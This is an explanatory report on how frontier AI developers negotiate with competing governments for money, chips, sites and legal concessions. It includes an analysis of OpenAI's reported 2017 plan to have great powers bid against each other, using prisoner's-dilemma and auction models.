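# How AI developers bargain with competing governments, and the risks of playing states against each other

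## What AI developers want from governments, and what governments can offer

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Training and running these models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, buildings to hold them and, at the largest planned sites, more electricity than London uses on average. Governments decide who may export the chips, who may connect to the grid and what may be built on a given piece of land. Some governments also own investment funds big enough to pay for a large part of this infrastructure. Frontier developers therefore negotiate with governments, often several at a time, and the terms they reach help determine where the most capable AI systems run, who can use them and whose law applies to them.

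*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. A developer's *home government* is the government of the country where it is based and whose law binds it most directly. For the four companies above, that is the United States. A *host government* is a foreign government that offers a developer money, land, electricity, customers or favourable rules. A *concession* is anything of value that a government gives a firm to win or keep its business, such as a subsidy, an export licence or lighter regulation.

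### The size of the need

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to the October tally in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) put the year's total at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Most of the money goes on chips and data centres, according to Financial Times reporting in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Some of this capacity serves other developers. Amazon, for example, built a very large cluster in Indiana for Anthropic.

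Even these companies can no longer pay for it all out of earnings. A Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) found that the same four firms (Google through its parent, Alphabet) and Oracle took in a record $542.9 billion from their operations between January and September 2026 and spent $556.9 billion on capital projects. A year earlier they had $143.5 billion left over.

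OpenAI has much less to draw on. It told investors that it would spend about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure by the end of 2030, according to a Financial Times report in CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). It expected $840 billion in revenue over the same period, so compute alone would cost more than its customers paid. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and was on course to use that up by 2028. The forecasts come from a presentation to investors, not signed contracts, and they change a lot. The compute figure was $600 billion in February, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The near-term shortfall is easier to estimate. OpenAI will burn about $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge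 to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

Capital is only one of the scarce inputs. The others are chips, power, land and permission.

The chips come largely from one American company, Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that Nvidia accounts for 40 per cent of capital spending by the major cloud providers and about 80 per cent among other operators of AI infrastructure, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). Chips cost much the same everywhere, so a country can hardly compete on their price, but it can offer developers an earlier date for switching them on.

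Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) tried to estimate what that speed is worth in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, counting construction, equipment, electricity, tax and revenue over twelve years. In the United States, a year's delay would cost the project roughly $550 million, about 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. They estimated that the time from project approval to first operation would be 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The model rests on many contestable assumptions, as they acknowledge, and the ranking of countries is more reliable than any single figure. The baseline also leaves out the 2026 war between the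 United States and Iran. When they added a year's delay and higher insurance and shipping costs, the UAE fell from first place to sixth.

American AI developers now struggle to get land and permission to build at home. Local opposition stalled $130 billion of American data-centre projects in three months, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Big Tech’s charm offensive to get data centres built* (Stan, 2026). Anger at data centres then became a potent issue in the midterm elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won control of Congress. Developers can also face opposition abroad. In Queensland, 595 public submissions opposed or asked to delay a planned data centre with Anthropic as its main long-term tenant, according to Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat*.

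### Three kinds of bargain

Developers bargain with governments for equity investment and loans from state funds, for chips and data-centre sites, and for changes to the law or exemptions from it.

The money often comes from a sovereign wealth fund, which is owned by a state or by a ruling family on its behalf. In February 2026 Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, invested $3 billion in xAI and became a significant minority shareholder, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Such investors matter most when others hold back. OpenAI set out in September 2026 to raise up to $30 billion but had to cut the target to $15–20 billion. By then, the largest backer of the reduced round was likely to be a group of Emirati investors that included MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund, according to TMTPost's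 *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*. MGX had also joined OpenAI's March round, and in January 2025 it was one of the first funders of Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre programme, according to Arab48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس* (2026).

Google's plans in Finland are an example of bargaining over sites. In September 2026 the company promised to invest €13 billion there over two years, in digital infrastructure, clean energy and local partnerships, according to IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026). Finland has cheap power and a cold climate that makes cooling easier. The US government becomes a third party to the bargain when the host needs its permission to import the chips, as with Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and its partners plan in Abu Dhabi.

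The most familiar legal exemptions are tax breaks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues valued typical American state incentives at $338 million over the life of the data centre they modelled. Developers also ask for changes to the rules on AI. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House giving companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government relief from state AI laws, and argued that burdensome state laws would benefit China.

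The terms of each of these bargains depend on what the parties can do without each other. A party's *outside option* is what it gets if the talks fail, and it has no reason to accept a worse deal.

| Party | What it brings | What it could do if talks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Investment, jobs, access to its models | Build in another country, find other investors, build less or later |
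| Host government | State capital, land, power, quick permits, customers | Court another developer or a Chinese supplier, invest its money elsewhere |
| Home government | Export licences, public contracts, sites and law at home | Refuse licences, restrict access to models, buy from a competitor |

As a rough illustration using the Carnegie figures, suppose two countries offer identical sites, except that one can have the chips running a year sooner. The developer gains about $550 million by choosing the faster country. That country's government can therefore ask for taxes, local investment or safety conditions that cost the developer up to about that much, and the developer will still prefer it. If a third government promises the same early date, the first can ask for almost nothing, even though its own site has not changed.

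### When a developer plays states against each other

*Playing states against each other* means making an offer or threat to one government that is persuasive because another government might accept or benefit instead. Many companies sell to dozens of governments without doing this. The test is whether the offer or threat would still be persuasive if no other governments were involved.

OpenAI's agreement with ADNOC, the Emirati state oil company, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is ordinary selling by this test. Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026) reports that ADNOC will use OpenAI's models in production, refining, logistics and trading. ADNOC would have the same reason to sign if no other state were interested in OpenAI. The 2025 proposal on state AI laws, by contrast, relied partly on competition with China. Without China, OpenAI could still have complained about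 the cost of obeying many different laws, but its case would have been much less urgent.

The test concerns what makes an offer persuasive and does not settle whether the developer acted in bad faith. A developer that mentions a competing bid may be giving a government true and useful information. Competition may also help a developer that names no other bidder, if everyone in the talks already has one in mind. Because the talks are private, outsiders will often be unable to apply the test with confidence. Public records can show that a developer had alternatives, but that does not establish that it used them as a threat.

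Research on states and AI companies helps explain why the two sides keep dealing with each other despite such pressure. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, argued against treating the relationship as zero-sum. They sorted it into four effects: states can strengthen or constrain companies, and companies can strengthen or undermine states. A state strengthens a company with subsidies, research money or priority access to chips and energy, and constrains it with fines, export controls or a refusal of grid power. A company can strengthen a state by raising its productivity and improving its public services, or undermine it by moving away to escape the law or threatening to do so.

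These effects mix in the UAE, which is at once OpenAI's investor, host and customer. A government in that position can offer a developer more than one that only hosts it, and would also lose more if relations worsened.

Singh and Reuel raise a plausible worry about companies threatening to relocate, but they offer little evidence for it. They point to Singapore, where the technology industry made up 17.7 per cent of the economy in 2024, and suggest that such dependence could let AI firms deter strict oversight, but they do not show a firm doing so there. They also grant that it is hard to tell whether companies undermine states on purpose. A threat to relocate depends on another government being willing to take the company in, and their framework leaves that government out because it pairs one state with one company.

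### Why the home government is different

American developers need things that only Washington can grant, so a host government cannot outbid Washington in the way it can outbid another host.

The most important thing a government can offer is an export licence. Export controls require a government licence before anyone sends listed goods or technology abroad, and they cover Nvidia's advanced chips. Abu Dhabi can supply the land, power and money for a data centre and still end up without the chips if the US Commerce Department refuses a licence. The department also worries about *diversion*, which is when someone passes controlled chips, or remote access to them, to a user the licence does not allow. On 16 November 2026 the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips to limit China's use of them, according to *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*, an Associated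 Press report in The Straits Times.

The US government can also restrict access to the models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, but the rule showed that a president can use export controls in this way.

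The home government is also a customer. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A developer that quarrels with Washington over a foreign deal therefore also risks its sales to the US government.

None of this gives a president unlimited control. On 20 November 2026 Donald Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, saying that China would otherwise take them all. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, noted that Trump gave no details and admitted that he had not yet told his officials. He also did not name a law that would allow the tax. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, as IBTimes UK explained, and the Supreme Court had already ruled in 2026 that the president's emergency economic powers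 do not authorise tariffs.

The threat still unsettled host countries. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, responded that American companies have good reason to keep some infrastructure outside the United States, since having it all in one place leaves them vulnerable. Information Age also reported a gloomier view from Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, who said that if one press conference in Washington can cast doubt on Australia's AI plans, the country has "a lease" and not sovereignty. Ralston's argument is stronger, because Marles explained only why developers might want to build in Australia, and Washington could still get in their way.

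### Main events, 2017 to 2026

- **2017:** OpenAI's leaders consider, then abandon, a plan to set world powers bidding for advanced AI.
- **October 2022:** The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- **April 2024:** Microsoft, then OpenAI's main backer, invests $1.5 billion in G42.
- **January 2025:** The Biden administration issues its rule on exports of chips and model weights.
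- **January 2025:** OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX launch Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres.
- **March 2025:** OpenAI asks the White House for relief from state AI laws.
- **May 2025:** The Trump administration withdraws the January export rule.
- **May 2025:** The United States and the UAE announce an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the site of Stargate UAE.
- **September 2025:** OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale announce Stargate UK.
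- **January 2026:** The UAE joins Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains.
- **February 2026:** Humain invests $3 billion in xAI.
- **March 2026:** OpenAI closes a $122 billion funding round, with MGX among the investors.
- **Spring 2026:** Iran's military threatens Stargate UAE.
- **September 2026:** Google announces its €13 billion investment in Finland.
- **Early November 2026:** OpenAI collects the first $11 billion of its reduced round, with Emirati investors taking part.
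- **16 November 2026:** The United States restricts remote access to its advanced chips.
- **20 November 2026:** Trump threatens to tax American companies that build data centres abroad.
- **November 2026:** Nine American partners, the UAE among them, pledge to safeguard sensitive AI technology.

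## The case against selling advanced AI to rival powers: OpenAI's 2017 plan

In 2017 OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory that needed another source of money because Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, was withdrawing. Several people who worked there say its leaders considered raising it from the world's great powers by making each government afraid that another would pay instead. Staff called this the "countries plan". OpenAI denies that it ever considered selling advanced AI to any country.

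Most of the public evidence comes from two 2026 magazine articles, one by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker and one by Kevin Roose in The Atlantic. Both drew on internal documents that are not public. The details below come from excerpts and other outlets' accounts of the two articles.

### What OpenAI's leaders reportedly proposed

The New Yorker reports that Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, became OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser in 2017. Dario Amodei, a senior OpenAI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic, had hired him. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avoid an AI arms race, suggesting that AI laboratories might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and current president, did not see how this would help the company beat its competitors. As Hedley remembers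 it, Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

Brockman reportedly suggested that OpenAI could instead profit from the rivalry between great powers, including China and Russia, perhaps by getting them to bid against each other. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against* also quotes Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time, calling the plan "a prisoner's dilemma" in which every country would have to pay OpenAI because holding back would itself become risky. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan to Pit World*, Hedley understood the reasoning to be that this approach had worked for nuclear weapons. He was appalled that his colleagues did not dispute his premise that they were discussing selling Vladimir Putin perhaps the most destructive technology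 ever invented.

In Roose's article, the plan began as an international alliance to share the benefits and manage the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It then became an auction in which governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, would bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI技術險賣給中俄！OpenAI黑歷史曝光 阿莫戴出走催生Anthropic*, a Taiwanese summary of the article.

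Roose credited the plan to both Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder. They reportedly argued that AGI would matter so much to national security that governments would eventually take it from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell it first and use the money to build it. This version comes from 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese account of the article. Someone who heard the pitch compared it to an eccentric start-up plan in which the last step is getting the government to pay.

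It is unclear what a government would have bought. 龙 describes rights to the technology, but 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) describes a contest for priority in using it. A state with exclusive rights could shut its rivals out for good, while a state with priority would get a head start of uncertain length. Priority is therefore worth less to the buyer and less frightening to everyone else.

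Many staff hated the plan. A junior researcher who heard about it at a company meeting remembers thinking it was completely insane. In December 2017 Amodei emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives to say that the plan would intensify an arms race, could lead to human rights atrocities and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. According to 量子位, he also asked how OpenAI could still claim to serve all of humanity once it had sold access to future AGI.

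The two magazines give different reasons for the end of the plan. Farrow and Marantz reported that OpenAI abandoned it after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley said that the prospect of losing staff always seemed to matter more to Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, than the danger of a war between great powers. In Roose's account, OpenAI shelved the plan when Microsoft invested. Both accounts could be true, since staff opposition may have stopped the work in 2017, and Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 would have removed the reason to resume it.

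### How good the evidence is

OpenAI called The New Yorker's description of the discussions "ridiculous" and said that, at most, "ideas were batted around at a high level" about ways to encourage cooperation between nations. It told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international collaborative project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

Despite the tone of these statements, OpenAI accepts that its leaders discussed a scheme involving several governments. It disputes that the governments would have bid against each other and that the product would have been AGI. Its version is consistent with Roose's account that the plan began as an alliance. It is harder to reconcile with Amodei's email, because a purely cooperative project is unlikely to have prompted a warning about an arms race.

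The email and the other internal records are the best evidence for the plan because people wrote them at the time, before today's commercial rivalry. But outsiders cannot read them in full, so they cannot check whether Amodei was objecting to a worked-out proposal or to an idea Brockman had raised in a meeting.

Personal recollection is weaker evidence, since Hedley and Clark were describing conversations from almost nine years earlier. Hedley's line about nuclear weapons is his impression of what his colleagues were thinking, not a quotation from Brockman, and his remark about Altman's motives is also an opinion. The New Yorker described Clark as OpenAI's policy director at the time, but his 2018 testimony to Congress, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, gives his title as Strategy and Communications Director. The discrepancy is trivial because Clark was well placed to know about the plan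 in either job.

Clark's present job matters more. He co-founded Anthropic and leads its policy work, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers, staff and investors. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product, according to Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*. Hedley is connected too, because Amodei hired him. The plan's best-known critics are therefore all on one side of a long and bitter quarrel, and the published accounts include no explanation from Brockman or Sutskever in their own words.

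Still, the story does not depend on those three people. Roose interviewed more than 150 people for a book on AGI, and five of them described the plan to him. Keach Hagey, a journalist and Altman biographer, learned from interviews at both companies of an early argument about selling AGI to governments or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought this completely unacceptable and Brockman did not, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*. The reporters may well have spoken to some of the same people, so their three articles should not count as independent confirmations.

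The story was not made up for the 2026 articles, because it was already circulating in 2024. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had just fired, said in a podcast interview that he had heard "from multiple people" about an old plan to fund and sell AGI through a bidding war between the United States, China and Russia. Al-Sibai reported the remark in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*. The remark is weak evidence about 2017. Aschenbrenner said in the same interview, Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, that he was at OpenAI in 2023, and he knew of the plan only at second hand. He was also in dispute with OpenAI about his dismissal and was launching an investment firm focused on AGI.

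It is likely that some of OpenAI's leaders proposed raising money from competing governments and that their colleagues took the proposal seriously enough to fight it. There is no evidence that OpenAI made an offer to any government. The furthest step anyone has described is a conversation with at least one potential donor, which The New Yorker reported.

### Why both states would pay

Clark's phrase comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In the original story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate rooms and offers each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Each suspect does better by talking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both kept quiet than if they both talked. In Clark's description, OpenAI would have had the prosecutor's role.

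Suppose OpenAI asks two rival states for funding. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the result for State A and the second is for State B. The numbers are invented, and zero means no change from before OpenAI asked.

| | State B refuses | State B funds |
|---|---|---|
| **State A refuses** | 0, 0 | −20, +10 |
| **State A funds** | +10, −20 | −5, −5 |

If B refuses, A gets 0 by refusing and 10 by funding. If B funds, A loses 20 by refusing and only 5 by funding. A does better by funding in either case, and so does B. Both states therefore fund and each ends up at −5, although each would have stayed at 0 if both had refused.

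One way to read the numbers is that funding OpenAI costs a state 5, a state gains an advantage worth 15 if it is the only funder, and it loses 20 if only its rival funds. If both fund, neither gains an advantage, each loses 5, and OpenAI collects 10.

OpenAI could charge more than this. At any price below 15, a state still does better by paying, whatever its rival does. Between 15 and 20, a state should pay only if it expects its rival to pay, so a company charging that much would want each government to think the other was about to sign.

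An arms race can be a prisoner's dilemma even when no one is selling anything. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, applies the same game to competition over AGI. The countries plan is unusual because a private company would have set up the dilemma on purpose and collected the payments.

### How a seller can profit by selling to nobody

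Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) had worked out the economics of such a scheme two decades earlier, in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*. They started from a puzzle about Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for these old-fashioned weapons but were very worried about who else might get them. Ukraine did not sell the missiles, but both powers rewarded it for agreeing to give them up. In 1994 Washington provided $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million for dismantling the weapons, with a further $200 million from President Clinton, while Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt.

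Their explanation rests on *externalities*, which are gains or losses that a deal causes to those who are not party to it. When one state buys a dangerous weapon, its rivals suffer a loss and may pay to prevent the sale.

The model has one seller, one indivisible object and any number of buyers. The seller announces the rules in advance, each buyer accepts or declines, and the seller then carries out the rules. The seller cannot take money from a buyer that declines or force the object on it. Unlike in an ordinary auction, a buyer that declines can still be hurt by a sale to someone else, because buyers cannot "escape to the moon", as Jehiel and colleagues put it. A buyer's outside option therefore depends on what the seller threatens to do if the buyer declines.

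This example has two states and one AI system. Each state values having the system at v = 10 and loses a = 40 if its rival gets it.

Suppose first that the seller sells to State A. By buying, A gains something worth 10 and avoids a loss of 40, so it will pay up to v + a = 50. B pays nothing because it suffers the full loss anyway, so the seller earns 50.

Now suppose the seller makes the same offer to both states. If both accept, both pay and neither gets the system. If one declines, the other gets the system. Each state will pay up to 40 to avoid the loss, so the seller earns 2a = 80 and keeps the system. Selling to neither is more profitable when 2a > v + a, that is, when a > v.

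To make sure that both states accept, the seller has to make accepting slightly better for each than refusing. Suppose it charges 39 if both accept and 9 if only one does. The results are then as follows.

| | State B declines | State B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **State A declines** | 0, 0 | −40, +1 |
| **State A accepts** | +1, −40 | −39, −39 |

Each state does better by 1 if it accepts, whatever the other does, so both accept and end up 39 worse off than if both had declined. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here the seller charges almost the most a frightened buyer would pay. Jehiel and colleagues proved that, apart from the small discount, the seller can't earn more under any scheme that lets buyers decline.

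For any number of buyers, and ignoring that discount, they give the seller's maximum revenue as

R = Σ aᵢ + max{0, maxᵢ (vᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ)}

Here aᵢ is the worst loss that buyer i could suffer from a sale to someone else, vᵢ is what the system is worth to buyer i, and aᵢⱼ is the loss that buyer j suffers if i gets the system. The first term is the sum of the buyers' worst losses. The second is what a sale would add, which is zero unless some buyer values the system at more than the total loss its purchase would cause the others. In the example, the first term is 80 and the second is zero, because 10 − 40 is negative. If each state valued the system at 60 instead, the second term would be 20, and the seller would do best to sell for 100.

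The seller can earn more from the threat when there are more potential buyers. With three states and the same values, it can collect 120 by selling to nobody, compared with 50 by selling to one. This may be why such a plan would include Russia as well as China and the United States, although no published account says that anyone at OpenAI had this paper in mind.

Jehiel and colleagues call the result efficient, meaning that it gives the highest total value to everyone involved, including the seller. A sale would create a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, so the total is higher if the seller keeps the system. The payments don't affect this total because they only move money between the parties.

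That conclusion does not carry over easily to AGI. Ukraine's missiles already existed, and part of the money it received went toward dismantling them. OpenAI had no AGI in 2017, so governments would have been paying to create it. The model also assumes that the object does no harm while the seller keeps it, but a government might reasonably fear a private company that held AGI, even one that promised never to sell it.

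### Whether real governments would have paid

The 80 in the example depends on a believable threat, buyers that cannot cooperate and a home government that does not intervene. OpenAI would have had trouble meeting any of these conditions.

If State A declines, the rules require the seller to let B have the system for about 10. But A would still pay up to 40 to stop that sale, so the seller has a strong incentive to bargain with A again. If A expects this, it can safely decline the first offer. Jehiel and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the seller can bind itself to its rules. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have done so. Its product did not exist, it had publicly committed to benefiting humanity, and its researchers, without whom it could not have delivered anything, talked about leaving over the idea alone.

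The model also fits software poorly. As the paper acknowledges, it covers a single object that only one buyer can have, but a developer can copy an AI system's weights as often as it likes. A state that paid 40 to keep the system from its rival could not easily know whether the company had secretly sold a copy or would repeat its threat the next year. Governments that expected this would pay less in the first place.

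The buyers might also cooperate. If both states decline, each saves 39, and a state that broke ranks would gain only 1. A small penalty for cheating, or a small payment between the two, would be enough to prevent that. And because states deal with each other for decades, a government that broke its word could expect retaliation. Jehiel and colleagues found that when buyers can pay each other, they can nearly always reach an agreement that leaves them better off than the seller's scheme. But if the seller can predict the agreement, it can design an offer that tempts one of them to break it. In the example, it could offer the system free to any state that accepts alone, which would raise that state's gain from 1 to 10.

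They thought some collusion between the United States and Russia over Ukraine's weapons was likely. They found it harder to imagine a credible deal in which Washington paid possible buyers in the Middle East not to buy. Cooperation over AI also looks difficult. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June 2026 of an agreement between the United States and China to control AI as they have controlled some weapons. But refusing to fund one company requires much less of two rivals than limiting their own AI programmes. Secrecy would be the harder problem, since either state could pay the company without telling the other.

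The biggest obstacle for OpenAI was its home government. Suppose State A is the United States and can forbid a sale to State B. The United States then has nothing to fear from declining, so its payment of 40 disappears. By the formula, the most OpenAI could earn is 40, all of it from B, in return for a promise not to supply the United States. No American company could expect to take Chinese or Russian money on those terms. If the US government forbids that deal too, OpenAI is left with one customer, and its revenue falls from 80 to at most 10. It would be lower still if the government took the technology.

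According to Roose, Brockman and Sutskever expected governments to seize AGI because of its importance to national security. But a government ready to seize AGI from an American company would surely also stop that company from selling it to Russia. Their premise may be a good argument for an early deal with Washington, but it is a poor one for an auction among rivals. The premise has also become more plausible since then, as Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026).

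The scheme would probably have raised far less money than is possible in theory. It could still have done harm, because a threat can frighten governments even if they don't pay.

### War and rushed development

Amodei objected in 2017 that the plan would speed up an arms race, and the auction model helps to explain how. In the two-state example the seller earns 2a, so revenue rises from 80 to 100 if each state's fear rises from 40 to 50, but stays the same if the system's usefulness to its owner, v, doubles from 10 to 20. A company using this scheme would have a financial reason to make governments more afraid of each other and little reason to make its product more useful.

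Altman reportedly used this kind of fear in dealing with Washington. From 2017 on, he told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. When they asked for his source, he said he had heard things. One official who looked into the claim concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch", as Landymore recounts from The New Yorker. This is one unnamed official's judgement, and asking one's own government for money is very different from holding an auction that includes Russia. By the test set out earlier, though, the request was an attempt to play states against each other, because it relied on fear of what China might gain.

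The model also limits buyers to accepting or declining. A frightened government could instead start its own AGI programme, steal the system, sabotage the company or attack the country where the computers are. If it could protect itself by building its own system for 25, it would not pay OpenAI 39. The threat would then have led to a second AGI project, started in a hurry by a government that believed its rival was ahead. If building took too long, sabotage or even a military strike might look better than waiting.

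How much governments would fear a rival getting AGI first depends on what they believe it can do. If it is only a very useful technology, a state that comes second loses some trade and some military advantage. Some of the people building it expect much more. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Altman described a possible future in which one company becomes powerful enough to shut out every rival. A government that thought a hostile power might gain that position would have reason to take extreme risks to prevent it.

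Another danger is that the seller really does sell the system, and to the wrong buyer. In the simple version of the model, everyone knows how much harm each buyer would do, but Jehiel and colleagues also studied buyers who keep this private. A bid shows how much a buyer wants the system but not how much harm it would do to others with it, so the seller has to rely on the average harm. Suppose there are two buyers, the average harm is 8, and one buyer values the system at 10, the highest value possible. If value and harm are unrelated, the seller's most profitable rule is to sell to that buyer, even if it would actually do harm of 40. Hedley's question about Putin concerned this kind of buyer.

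The argument that the plan would have rushed AI development is stronger than the argument that it would have led to war. Rushed development requires only that governments and companies spend more and move faster when they fear losing, and the payments would also have helped OpenAI build AGI sooner. War requires a government to decide that an attack is better than all its other options, and nobody has shown that a commercial offer would push a nuclear power that far. Specialists also disagree about how much of the danger comes from competition. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the greatest risks lie in the uncertain period before AGI or in the race to reach it.

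OpenAI's side can simply reply that none of this happened. People at a young laboratory discussed a bad idea, colleagues objected, and the laboratory dropped it. Organisations need to be able to discuss extreme possibilities without critics treating each one as a policy. A company that thought AGI might transform international relations would have been negligent not to ask what role governments should play. The alliance that reportedly came first was a respectable answer to that question, and close to what Hedley himself wanted.

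This reply is right about the outcome, since OpenAI sold nothing to Russia or China under the plan, and the episode cannot show that it would try to do so today. The reply is less accurate about what happened in 2017. People talked about resigning over the idea, and executives raised it at a company meeting and with a potential donor. Neither would be usual for a stray remark in a brainstorming session, so "proposal" is a fairer word than "brainstorm" or "plot".

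The 2017 plan is also not good evidence about OpenAI's later deals. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses the plan together with Altman's involvement in the Gulf as a national security concern. Both involve a developer seeking money from foreign states, but the Gulf states are American partners, and the largest of the deals needed the US government's permission. Critics of those deals have to show what is wrong with their terms.

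How the plan ended is more relevant to the present. As far as anyone has reported, no law or regulator stopped it. According to The New Yorker, it was stopped by a group of employees whom OpenAI needed to keep. Employees can do this only while they know about a proposal and are hard to replace. According to The Atlantic, OpenAI gave the plan up because it found a richer investor in the United States. OpenAI now expects to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute, and Microsoft alone can no longer meet that need.

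## The developers' case for raising money and computing power abroad

OpenAI and Anthropic defend their dealings with foreign governments by arguing that the most capable models cost more than investors at home will readily supply, and that spreading the technology benefits people in more countries. OpenAI, which also builds abroad, adds that foreign sites can bring more computing power into use quickly.

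### Money, electricity and access

In a leaked July 2025 message, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" of capital and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it (Oladimeji, 2025, *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*).

Private investors, however, have been willing to fund AI developers. In February 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and Nvidia and Japan's SoftBank committed $30 billion each, for a total of $110 billion, according to Nairametrics.

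The argument better fits the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors normally propose the terms of such a round, but *OpenAI in talks with UAE funds, BlackRock for $30 billion funding round* (Ludlow, Torrence and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI presented the valuation as fixed before it had a lead investor. Emirati funds discussed investing up to $10 billion. OpenAI later cut the round to at most $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. If the Emiratis still invested $10 billion, they would supply at least half of the smaller round, but nobody has published the final figure.

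Even this does not prove that OpenAI needed a foreign state's money, because it could have offered its shares at a lower price. Raising $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion costs the existing owners about 1.6 per cent of the company. At March's valuation of $852 billion, it would have cost them about 2.3 per cent. A lower price might also have alarmed other investors, which could have raised the cost further. Still, the evidence that foreign state money got OpenAI a better price is much stronger than the evidence that the money was unavailable elsewhere.

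The case for building abroad depends on electricity and permits more than on land. By June 2025 OpenAI had received hundreds of proposals for sites in more than 20 American states (OpenAI, 2025). It had already asked the US government to promise to buy power from new energy projects, to create zones with faster permits and to use the Navy's experience with compact reactors.

Based on the Carnegie estimates, a developer that chooses the UAE over the United States saves two months, worth roughly $90 million. This gain is useful but not decisive, and it disappears in the war scenario. Foreign capacity is more valuable to a developer that has run out of good American sites and wants to build in both places at once.

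OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) compares AI to electricity as a form of national infrastructure, and says models must work in local languages and comply with local laws to be useful. OpenAI also points to large gaps in use. In Singapore, where access to AI tools is broad, people send more than three times as many messages about coding as the average, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. Singapore is also rich and well educated, so access may not explain the difference.

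Amodei made a similar argument about the Gulf, calling the sale of Anthropic's services there "pure positive" because it could improve health and economic development. This is a good reason to sell AI abroad, but a weaker one for building data centres there or taking a government's money, since a country can have the models without either. Estonia's agreement with OpenAI, for example, puts an educational version of ChatGPT into secondary schools.

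### From chip fundraising to OpenAI for Countries

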